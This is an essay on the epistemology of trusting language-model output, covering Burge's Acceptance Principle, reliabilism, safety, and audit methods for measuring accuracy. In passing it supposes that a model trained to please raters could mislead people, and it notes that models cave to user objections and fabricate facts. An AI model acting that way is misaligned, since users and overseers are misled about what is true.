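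Rational people sometimes lie, however, because it is in their interest. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anybody's interests. A liar's reason fails at this function, even if the lie can serve his interests. Without signs of a special motive, a hearer may presume that the speaker is sincere and that her reason is working properly.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. He points out that something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's sense of danger, for example, may raise false alarms most of the time and still keep enough rabbits alive. Also, people often report what they have seen, and those reports are reliable only if their perception is. Burge himself no longer thinks perception has to be reliable, even in normal conditions.

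Graham's remaining doubt is whether reason requires sincerity. He agrees that reason should lead a thinker to true beliefs, whatever she would like to believe. A woman who ignores strong evidence of her husband's affair may be happier for it, but she is irrational in one respect. It doesn't follow that reason should also lead her to give other people true beliefs, because asserting something is an action, and people choose actions by weighing what they want. Someone who naps instead of walking because she wants rest more than fresh air isn't irrational in any respect, and the same may be true of someone who tells a well-judged lie.

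This seems right to me as an objection to Burge's second step. If people are mostly honest because of facts about human social life, such as the consequences liars face, then showing that a machine is rational wouldn't be enough to show that it is honest.

### Do hearers need positive grounds?

The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, a prominent opponent of the Acceptance Principle, argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a hearer should assess a speaker's honesty and competence instead of trusting the speaker by default. Defenders of the principle reply that children learn from adults long before they can assess anybody. According to Graham, opponents usually concede this and answer that adults know a great deal about when to believe people.

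The two views rarely lead to different verdicts about conversations between adults. The man on the train has talked to thousands of people and knows that few of them lie about their home town. Burge himself wondered, with some exaggeration, whether the bare entitlement ever decides what anyone over eleven may believe. The views differ much more about a new kind of source. On Fricker's view, someone who uses a language model for the first time has little reason to believe it, since what she knows about people may not apply. If Burge's principle covers generated text, she is entitled to believe the first answer she gets.

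Perhaps hearers don't need grounds in advance for believing a statement if they are good at noticing falsehoods. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, credits this idea to the philosopher Adam Carter and illustrates it with a calculation. Suppose 60 per cent of a system's statements are true, and a reader believes 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100 statements, she believes 54 true ones and 4 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the statements she believes are true.

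A reader needs some grounds for believing a text, and plausibility may be weak grounds. Suppose about 60 per cent of the statements she reads are true, and that 98 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones sound plausible. If she believes every statement that sounds plausible, only about 62 per cent of her beliefs will be true. Iizuka warns that nobody knows whether readers can detect a model's falsehoods as they can a person's.

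### Burge on computer printouts

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer took more than a month to work through 1,834 cases, and the proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe the philosophical dispute that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem relied on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. If so, mathematicians know the theorem the way scientists know the result of an experiment.

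Burge disagreed in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma can use it later without a premise that her memory is reliable. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, and Appel and Haken likewise relied on reasoning the computer had done. Burge concluded that they were entitled to accept the printouts unless they had reason to think the machine was faulty.

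Appel and Haken understood every stage of their program, which did what they would have done themselves, only faster. Duede and Davey call this mathematical transparency. Burge contrasts it with a genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. Other mathematicians may believe her theorems, but they are reasoning from her record of always being right.

Duede and Davey argue that language models are like the genius. Researchers understand how training works, but they generally can't say what rules a trained network follows to get from a question to an answer. Even a network that had never made a mistake about map colouring would provide only inductive grounds for believing the theorem. But if a model writes out a formal proof, people can run a transparent proof-checker on it and are then entitled to accept the result.

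The comparison with the genius doesn't settle the matter for ordinary claims. Burge allows the man on the train to believe the woman because he can take her to be a rational source, even though he can't trace how her brain produced her answer either. If a language model were also a rational source, it might not need to be transparent.

### Is there a rational source behind the text?

Training offers another explanation of why a model's output is intelligible. Rational people wrote most of the text the model learned from, and its sentences make sense because theirs did. Intelligible output is therefore a sign that there were rational authors, but they may never have considered the claim in question. When DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, each answer was a possible date because the model had learned from what people wrote, but none of those people need have believed that he was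 born on any of those dates.

A model might still pass on what the people who wrote its training text knew, as memory passes on what a person once learned. Graham calls memory conditionally reliable because what people remember is mostly true if what they originally believed was mostly true. Language models don't always meet even this standard, since Kalai and colleagues' bound implies that they can invent rare facts even when trained on only true statements.

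Or the system itself may be a rational source, as Cappelen and Dever would say ChatGPT already is. Many current systems search for information, run programs and revise an answer when a test fails. This is closer to what Burge had in mind than predicting words is. But a reader can't tell from an answer's intelligibility whether the system did any of this. And if Graham is right about sincerity, a rational system could still mislead people, especially if its training rewarded it for pleasing raters.

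### Does a model present anything as true?

The Acceptance Principle covers only claims presented as true, not guesses or suggestions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current language models don't assert anything. They say that to make assertions, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the agents it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second.

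That failure alone doesn't put generated text outside Burge's principle. Nobody could sanction Appel and Haken's computer, yet Burge counted its printouts as presenting something as true. Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use a system to make assertions on their own behalf. If an airline's chatbot states the refund rules, the airline may be asserting them. A passenger who believes the answer is then trusting the airline and can complain to it if the answer is wrong.

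Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that people who talk to chatbots usually engage in make-believe. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended. Similarly, Mallory argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but users imagine that a character has told them something, and they need not be deluded to do this. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary tried ELIZA, his early therapy program, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking, but Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

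People can learn facts through make-believe, as when they imagine Italy as a boot to remember where a town is. But pretending that something speaks doesn't make it a good source. Mallory thinks people can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from the voice assistant Siri but not from a Ouija board, although they can pretend that either one speaks. He thinks people trust a pocket calculator because its results reliably match correct arithmetic. On his view, then, a chatbot presents claims as true only within the make-believe, and a user needs something like the system's reliability to justify actually believing them.

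Ori Freiman, whose work Iizuka discusses, doubts that beliefs drawn from chatbots fit the usual categories of testimony-based and instrument-based belief. Testimony seems to require a speaker with intentions or responsibilities, while theories of instruments deal with devices like thermometers, which don't produce sentences. Freiman proposes a new category of technology-based beliefs, but Iizuka objects that Freiman hasn't worked out when such beliefs are justified.

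Iizuka suggests classifying a reader's beliefs by how she treats the output. If she takes it at face value, she treats the system as a testifier. If she interprets it, she treats the system as an instrument, like someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 and concludes it is about five to two. Treating the system as a testifier doesn't make it a rational source, so that treatment alone can't give her Burge's entitlement. Treating it as an instrument requires grounds much like those Fricker asks for. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Iizuka adopts with some changes, an instrument must be reliable and its user must have some basis for assuming so, such as its past results or other people's recommendations.

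*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasises that readers of generated text have nobody to hold accountable for its claims. A person who asserts something stakes her reputation on it, and others can question her and see whether she changes her mind. The essay concludes that people shouldn't share generated text as though a person had written it.

One reader replied to the essay with two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that refutes a famous conjecture in arithmetic, and the second contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses. If both turned out to be generated, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worthless. Another reader pointed out that if someone shares a generated summary and says she has reviewed it closely, her remark is testimony. Both replies are correct, but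 neither shows that an unchecked text deserves belief, because the number can be checked independently and a person vouches for the summary.

### When the reader knows that a model wrote it

A reader who mistakes an AI-generated note for one written by a cook is in the same position as the man beside the liar. On Burge's view, she is entitled to believe the note until she has a reason not to. Learning that a model wrote it may be such a reason, even though it doesn't show the note is false.

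*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), by Anna-Sara Malmgren, distinguishes two entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's understanding of what a source presents as true and one to rely on the source's rationality. A reader who learns that a model wrote a text can still understand what it means, but she can explain why it makes sense without supposing that a rational and sincere author wrote it. She also has reason to think she is outside normal conditions, because she learned to understand language from people. It is less clear that a child who grows up talking to chatbots would be outside normal conditions, but for her to be entitled to believe them, believing them would still have to be reliable in the conditions in which she learned.

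Generated text might deserve at least as much trust as human text if, as one commenter on the LessWrong essay believes, most recent models are more reliable than most people. That may be true on many topics, but then the reason to trust the text is the models' record, not the text's intelligibility.

Suppose one model has answered 95 per cent of a reader's cooking questions correctly and another only 60 per cent, and that all their answers were intelligible, including the wrong ones. If she has nothing else to go on, she should be about 95 per cent confident in the first model's next answer and 60 per cent confident in the second's. The difference comes entirely from the models' records. Intelligibility lets her understand what she would be believing, but it doesn't raise either figure, because its likelihood ratio is 1 when true and false answers are equally intelligible.

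A defender of Burge could object that a good record only removes a doubt and so restores the original entitlement. This does happen in other cases. If a man sees a red wall and then hears that a red lamp is shining on it, he should doubt that the wall is red. If he then learns that the lamp is off, he can trust his eyes again, because the usual connection between the wall's colour and its appearance is intact.

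A model's record of accuracy gives the reader a different reason for belief, like the one mathematicians have for believing the genius. It doesn't restore the connection that Burge's argument relies on, because a model can be accurate without being a rational and sincere author. The reader would regain her original entitlement if she learned that a cook had written the note and someone had mislabelled it. A long and varied record might be evidence that the model itself is rational, but her belief would still depend on the record.

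The reader doesn't have to think about the system's record of accuracy each time. A cook who has used one system for years may accept its answers as automatically as she reads her oven thermometer. On Goldman's account of justification, her beliefs could be justified even if she couldn't cite any accuracy figures, as long as the habit is reliable. If she switched to a system that wrote just as clearly but was often wrong, the same habit would no longer justify her beliefs.

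## Can trust rest on the system's record instead of the text?

Under Goldman's account of justification, called process reliabilism, the cook who believes her system out of habit can be justified without reasoning from its record, as long as her habit mostly leads her to true beliefs.

A process can have a good record without being reliable. A clock that stopped at noon has a perfect record if its owner has looked at it only twice, both times at noon. A new thermometer has no record but may be very reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán therefore treats reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would usually produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Its record is evidence of this propensity only if the past cases resemble the future ones.

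Some philosophers want more than reliability. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can reliably pass on information but have no reasons of their own for it, and that people who depend on them may stop learning the reasons themselves. That would be a loss for a physics student. But Hila also allows people who lack the reasons for a claim to assess the reliability of its source instead. A cook who only needs a recipe to work can reasonably do that.

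### Durán's three kinds of indicator

Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's idea to algorithms. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán and Pozzi contrast this with transparency, which would justify an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. Computational reliabilism is attractive because it doesn't require people to follow all the calculations inside a language model, which nobody can do. They look instead for signs that the algorithm is reliable, which Durán sorts into three kinds.

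Technical performance covers how well developers specified, coded, tested and maintained the algorithm. It also includes accuracy and error rates, validation (such as comparing a predicted course of disease with data from earlier patients), and the history of similar software. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of bugs in its program. Durán counts its poor testing, cryptic error messages and lack of a backup safety mechanism as signs of unreliability.

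Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates established theories and expert knowledge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. The system contained a graph that connected drugs, genes and diseases, so the researchers could relate its suggestion to known biology. For example, baricitinib inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

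The remaining kind is acceptance through community debate. After the researchers published their suggestion, Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning for some patients, and further laboratory tests supported their original suggestion.

Durán holds that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient to justify a system's outputs. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 ID photos to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. The network had about a 95 per cent chance of ranking a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's, which Durán reports as an accuracy of about 95 per cent. He argues that its outputs were unjustified however accurate they were, because the network had no connection to any theory of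 crime.

This conclusion fits badly with his own definition. If the network really would classify 95 per cent of people correctly over an appropriate range of cases, it would be reliable, and its outputs would be justified under reliabilism. A better explanation is that the network would not be that accurate over such a range. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the two groups of photos came from different kinds of source and that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly, so the network may have learned to detect smiles. If so, the lack of a theory was a warning that its accuracy might not carry over to other photos. Durán's second and third kinds of indicator make most sense as evidence about whether a measured accuracy will hold in new cases.

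Durán also concedes that his list is incomplete, that indicators can conflict, and that he has no rule for weighting them. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgement. Whether an assessor in those two countries approved it would have depended on whether they gave more weight to the American record or to local practice. Durán replies that indicators depend on context and that fallible people can't expect a final list. This is a fair defence of an incomplete list, since bridge inspectors also extend their checklists after a collapse, but it doesn't help two assessors who disagree about weights. Directly measuring accuracy on the user's own kind of question would settle most such disputes, so that measurement should outrank the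 other indicators wherever it is available.

### Do the indicators survive if nobody checks for truth?

If a model's developers, users and critics all judge its outputs only by plausibility, they cannot calculate its accuracy or error rate, because both require knowing which answers are correct. They can still test whether the software crashes and whether a reworded question gets the same reply. But the history of similar software becomes a worse guide to reliability. Durán thinks that practices with visible success tend to last while others die out. If plausibility is the only visible success, developers will keep whatever makes text plausible, including practices that make false answers more convincing.

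The evidence from scientific practice holds up better, because it depends on outside checks that scientists made earlier. A physicist can reject the false pasta note without a thermometer. Durán describes a program by Caruana and colleagues that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient and rated people with asthma as low risk. This matched the hospital data, but physicians found it implausible. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals treated them more intensively, so using the program to decide who needed treatment could have been disastrous. The experts' sense of plausibility exposed a real problem here, but it would not have exposed a wrong birthday or page number. Developers also don't usually build the physics of boiling into a language model the way BenevolentAI's developers built their graph into their system.

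Debate is useful if the participants contribute evidence. Favalli and colleagues knew how baricitinib affects signals between cells, and other researchers had laboratories where they could run experiments. If the participants could only compare how convincing the outputs were, they might all agree on a convincing falsehood.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that reliability depends on how bad an algorithm's errors are as well as how frequent. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number. One failure after many successful runs hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys held that such an error should make people stop treating the software as reliable.

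Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that serious errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Tests of a face recognition program on uncovered faces become inadequate once people start wearing surgical masks. Wu and Zhang relied on an incorrect indicator when they treated accuracy on photos as enough to support claims about crime. NarxCare, an American system, wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Here an indicator was missing, because nobody had considered whether the system could tell her prescriptions from theirs.

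Durán adds that some serious errors are just bad luck, as when a student who understands the mathematics makes a slip in an exam. To distinguish these from systematic errors, he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. When a change of context causes systematic errors, he would limit the claim of reliability to certain conditions. For example, a program might be reliable only for uncovered faces.

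Rerunning a language model is less informative than rerunning an ordinary program, because a lasting fault may not produce the same error each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai because it had not learned the right one. If a model recommends a lethal dose of a drug in 2 per cent of its answers to a question, someone who sees the error and asks again has only a 2 per cent chance of getting the same error, though the danger remains. A developer should therefore repeat the question many times and count all serious errors, whether or not they are identical.

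Conditional reliability is a better reply, and it answers much of Humphreys's objection. The Ariane software had built its record on a different rocket, so the record was poor evidence about Ariane 5. Humphreys is still right that a success rate is not enough, because users also need an estimate of how much harm an error would do.

### Reliable for whom, and about what?

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that reliability in Goldman's sense belongs to a person and a system together. Suppose a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limitations will be more careful. The same display can therefore lead the novice to many false beliefs and the more careful person to mostly true ones. Durán (2025) accepts that the process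 includes the setting where people use an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out the consequences. One consequence for chatbots is that a physicist and a novice who ask the same questions about boiling may end up with different shares of true beliefs, because the physicist rejects more of the false answers.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In an example from philosophy, a man sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers that the bank is open then. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would want him to check first. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what he knows or only what he should do. Users of a system don't have to settle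 this. If acting on a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, they should act only when the answer is more than 95 per cent likely to be right.

Most users can't assess a system's reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which describes the system's main components, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This is a sensible division of labour, and it fills a gap in Durán's original account. The certifiers would still have to compare outputs with the facts. If they looked only at plausibility, users would learn little from the certificate that they couldn't see for themselves.

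According to Magnus, even a good certifier can't give a chatbot a single truth ratio, meaning the share of its outputs that are true. A ratio for ChatGPT implies nothing about Gemini, and either chatbot's developer may change the model between conversations. The ratio also depends on the topic, the wording of the request and what the user asked earlier.

A system's advertised overall accuracy can be wrong for individual users, because accuracy varies by topic and users ask about different things. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time on rare topics, which make up a tenth of its requests, it must be right about 99 per cent of the time on everything else. A cook who asks only about common dishes can then expect about 99 per cent of her answers to be right. A historian who divides her questions equally between common and rare topics can expect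 about 79 per cent, and a genealogist who asks only about obscure people can expect 60 per cent.

This is an instance of the generality problem for reliabilism. The genealogist's belief results from using a chatbot, from using this chatbot, and from using this chatbot on an obscure person. These processes can have different truth ratios, and Goldman's definition doesn't determine which one matters. Doctors face a similar problem when they ask how well a drug works, and they look for results on patients like their own. A user can likewise look for the narrowest relevant class of questions for which there is enough data. Changes to the model are harder to deal with. A hospital may be able to keep using a version it has tested, but someone who uses a chatbot's public website usually can't.

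Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies reliabilism to the user's opinion of the system. He distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, both of which can change over time. On his account, a credence (a belief held with some degree of confidence) in a system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a way of assessing systems that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness.

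The two models in the cooking example were equally clear, but one was right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60. A user who judges them by their prose might expect each to be right 90 per cent of the time. She is nearly correct about the first model, but her credence in it isn't justified, because she would have reached the same estimate for any fluent model. If she checked a sample of answers from each, her estimates would vary with their accuracy. Ferrario's standard therefore excludes assessments based only on qualities that accurate and inaccurate systems share. Finding out whether a method of assessment meets the standard requires measuring how accurate the systems are.

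### Could the answer easily have been false?

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that it is unsafe. An outcome is safe if it couldn't easily have failed to occur. Someone who dangles from a penthouse and keeps her grip avoids a fatal fall, but not safely, because she could easily have fallen, unlike someone watching television inside.

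A method's reliability depends on how often it leads to error, while a belief's safety depends on how much would have to change for it to be false. Suppose a woman concludes that her lottery ticket has lost because the odds against it were ten million to one. Her method is extremely reliable, but Pritchard denies that she knows the ticket lost, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, even though newspapers presumably misprint results more often than once in ten million.

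Pritchard holds that both trustworthiness and knowledge require safety. In his view, generative AI usually gives true answers because it was trained to imitate knowledgeable people, but it is indifferent to truth and can easily produce a fabrication. Someone who believes a claim only because a generative system produced it therefore doesn't know it, even if it is true. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they check its outputs or have other support for them.

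His evidence that AI is unsafe is rather weak. He observes that systems readily withdraw false claims when a user objects, but they often withdraw true ones too. He also mentions that changing a few pixels in an image can completely change how a system describes it. The study he cites tested image classifiers, and the researchers searched for changes that would cause errors, so it doesn't show how easily errors arise in normal use.

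It is also doubtful that indifference to the truth makes a speaker's statements unsafe. Pritchard himself discusses a creationist teacher who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. He denies that she is trustworthy as a person, but agrees that her pupils should rely on what she tells them. Her statements are safe because she follows the curriculum, even though she doesn't believe them. A language model's statements could be safe for a similar reason if something kept them close to the facts.

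A better question would be how stable a particular answer is. If a model writes "lower" in 97 per cent of its attempts at a sentence about boiling and "higher" in the other 3 per cent, a different random choice could have made the sentence false, much as in the lottery. If the model answers correctly on every attempt, however the user words the question, a small change wouldn't have made that answer wrong. So its answer about boiling may be safe while its guess at a birthday is not. Pritchard could reply that the reader's method is to believe whatever the system writes, which could easily mislead her on the next question. But he would need to explain why her method isn't "believing the system about boiling", which is the generality problem again.

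Pritchard remarks that parachutes have a reserve so that a jumper can't easily be left without one. A system has a similar backup if it looks up a figure on the USDA's page, compares its answer with the page and withholds the answer if they differ. It would give a wrong figure only if the page were wrong or the comparison failed. Many systems that cite sources check less thoroughly. The specialised legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested retrieved real cases but sometimes cited them for points the cases didn't support. A system that only checks whether its own answer sounds right may repeat its mistake.

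The argument from safety is therefore strongest against systems that guess at arbitrary facts and can check them only for plausibility, and much weaker against systems that put every claim through a good outside check. Pritchard doubts that agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will do better, because it extends generative AI. But a safe system can have an unsafe part. For example, a mathematician who guesses wildly but publishes only the theorems that a sound proof-checker accepts couldn't easily publish a false one.

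It is less clear that someone making a decision should care about safety in addition to reliability. Pritchard asks whether anyone would trust a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but could easily fail. Nobody should, but one failure in a hundred jumps is unacceptable however sturdy the parachute is. A sensible jumper would prefer a delicate parachute that failed once in a million jumps. Fragility does matter for predictions, because it is a reason to expect that a good record won't last. A car that barely starts every morning may have a perfect record and still fail on the first colder day.

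### What an audit can establish

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs only for plausibility. They accept 990 and reject 10, and all 10 are false. The system's accuracy on these outputs is then at most 99 per cent, but it could be as low as zero, because all 990 plausible outputs could also be false. Nobody would expect that from a current model, but only because people have checked such models for truth before. If the reviewers checked another 9,000 outputs in the same way, the lower limit would still be zero.

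Now suppose an auditor picks 100 of the outputs at random, looks up each claim and finds that 92 outputs are correct. Her best estimate of the system's accuracy is 92 per cent. To allow for luck in the choice of outputs, she can use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is the share of correct outputs in a sample of size *n*, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

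where *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here they are about 85 and 96 per cent. If many auditors used this method, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. So 100 outputs checked for truth tell the auditor more about accuracy than 10,000 checked for plausibility.

The sample has to be random. If the auditor picks outputs that are easy to look up, she will probably include too many on common topics, and the formula can't correct for this. Even a random sample gives imprecise estimates for small groups of questions. If a tenth of the requests concern rare topics, her sample will contain about ten of them, and if six of those are correct, the interval for rare topics runs from 31 to 83 per cent. If she instead checked 100 outputs on rare topics alone and 60 were correct, the interval would run from 50 to 69 per cent.

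Ruling out rare errors of the kind that worried Humphreys requires checking many outputs. If 3 per cent of a system's outputs contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. An auditor who finds no dangerous errors in 100 outputs can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, she would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find none.

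### Combining cheap ratings with checked answers

Checking claims takes time, while an automated judge can rate thousands of outputs cheaply. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, explain how to combine the two without assuming that the cheap ratings are accurate. An automated judge rates a large number *N* of outputs, and people check a separate random sample of *n* outputs, which the judge also rates. Let *f* be 1 if the judge accepts an output and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if an output is really correct and 0 if it isn't. The estimated accuracy is

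(average of *f* over the *N* unchecked outputs) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* checked outputs).

The second average measures how much too high or too low the judge's ratings are, and adding it corrects the first. For example, suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of 10,000 unchecked outputs. People check another 200 and find 174 correct, or 87 per cent. The judge accepts 186 of these 200, including 14 incorrect ones, and rejects 2 correct ones. The average of *y* − *f* is therefore (2 − 14)/200 = −0.06, and the estimated accuracy is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89.

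The combined estimate is higher than 87 per cent because the judge accepted 93 per cent of the checked outputs and 95 per cent of the others, which suggests that the checked sample was slightly worse than average. The combined estimate's margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 4.7 using the 200 checked outputs alone.

The correction works even for a very bad judge, but then the judge's ratings add nothing. If the judge accepts every output, the estimate is 1 + (0.87 − 1) = 0.87, the same as the result from the checked sample. A judge that accepts nearly everything plausible does little better. Ratings that vary at random can make the estimate less precise, so a later version of the method gives the ratings less weight when they predict the truth poorly. In both versions, plausibility ratings help only to the extent that they differ between true and false outputs.

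Several groups have used this approach to evaluate language models. In *ARES*, Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2023) applied it to systems that retrieve documents before answering. They used a few hundred human annotations to correct automated judgments, including whether the documents supported the answers. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Pierre Boyeau and colleagues (2024) reported that adding GPT-4's ratings could help as much as collecting up to 50 per cent more human labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Chungpa Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend a related correction based on how often the judging model accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

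The reduction in checking is limited for the strongest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of answers that must be checked by more than half. An auditor who would otherwise check 1,000 of the model's answers would still have to check at least 500.

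## When is it enough for a generated proposal to be plausible?

A cook who reads the false pasta note can take the pasta out early, taste it, and put it back in the pot if it is still hard. She doesn't have to believe the note to do this. She only needs a reason to think the advice is worth trying, which can be much weaker than a reason to believe it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the kind of inference that supplies such reasons abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact and notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, so she has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. A flat battery would explain why a car won't start, but so would an empty tank, so the driver can suspect both without believing either. Peirce thought that abduction only suggests hypotheses, which then need testing. He also argued that the order of testing should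 depend on how easy each hypothesis is to test as well as how probable it is. The driver may think the battery is the more likely cause and still check the fuel gauge first because that is quicker.

Larry Laudan, another American philosopher, drew a related distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but could reasonably pursue a newer one that has solved fewer if it is making faster progress. A scientist can therefore sensibly work on two theories that contradict each other, which would be absurd if she had to believe whatever she worked on. Laudan's criterion is hard to apply to a proposal that a language model has just written, since nobody has made any progress with it yet, whereas Peirce's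 concern with cost applies immediately.

### When testing pays

Suppose a model writes 100 proposals, of which 5 are sound. A test costs 1 unit, and a sound proposal is worth 10 units once a test has identified it. Testing pays if the share of sound proposals among those tested, multiplied by 10, is more than 1. The table compares testing everything with testing only the proposals that pass a reader's plausibility filter:

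| Proposals tested | Sound | Unsound | Cost | Value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Those that pass a strict filter | 4 | 16 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Those that pass a lax filter | 4 | 76 | 80 | 40 | −40 |

The strict filter rejects one sound proposal but makes it worthwhile to test all those that pass. Four out of five of these are still unsound, so a reader who believed them without testing would usually be wrong.

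The lax filter passes 80 per cent of the sound proposals and 80 per cent of the unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Five per cent of the proposals it passes are sound, the same as in the original hundred, and it loses less than testing everything only because it means fewer tests. A filter needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to break even. Training the model to write more convincingly without improving its ideas can turn a strict filter into a lax one.

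The value of a filter also depends on the resources each test uses. If a test uses 0.1 units, testing all 100 proposals yields a net gain of 40, while the strict filter yields 38, because the sound proposal it rejects is worth more than the 80 tests it saves. When tests use very few resources, it is better to test every proposal.

The calculation assumes that a failed test does no harm beyond using up the time and materials needed to run it, and that the test can distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones. Tasting pasta to see whether it is cooked meets both conditions. Eating a wild mushroom to find out whether it is edible fails the first. A quick, badly designed experiment may fail the second, as when someone abandons a good idea after trying it on a few unsuitable examples.

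### What happened when people tested plausible ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well research ideas work when somebody carries them out. In an earlier study, experts had judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system that produced the AI ideas generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The system had therefore already selected the ideas it rated highest.

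Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from one of seven topics in language processing, without telling them whether it came from a person or from the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the projects. The table gives average scores out of 10:

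| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure beforehand, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. With only 43 projects, though, the final difference could be due to chance. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

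An idea's scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, which is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to use plausibility as a filter. Reviewers who had seen the experiments tended to be less excited by the AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand. Some of this may be noise, since both sets of scores are opinions. The model is also long out of date. But expert reviewers are about as good a plausibility filter as anyone could hire, and here they seem to have been closer to the lax filter than to the strict one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers of an unexecuted idea "often" speculate, whereas reviewers of a finished project have its experimental results.

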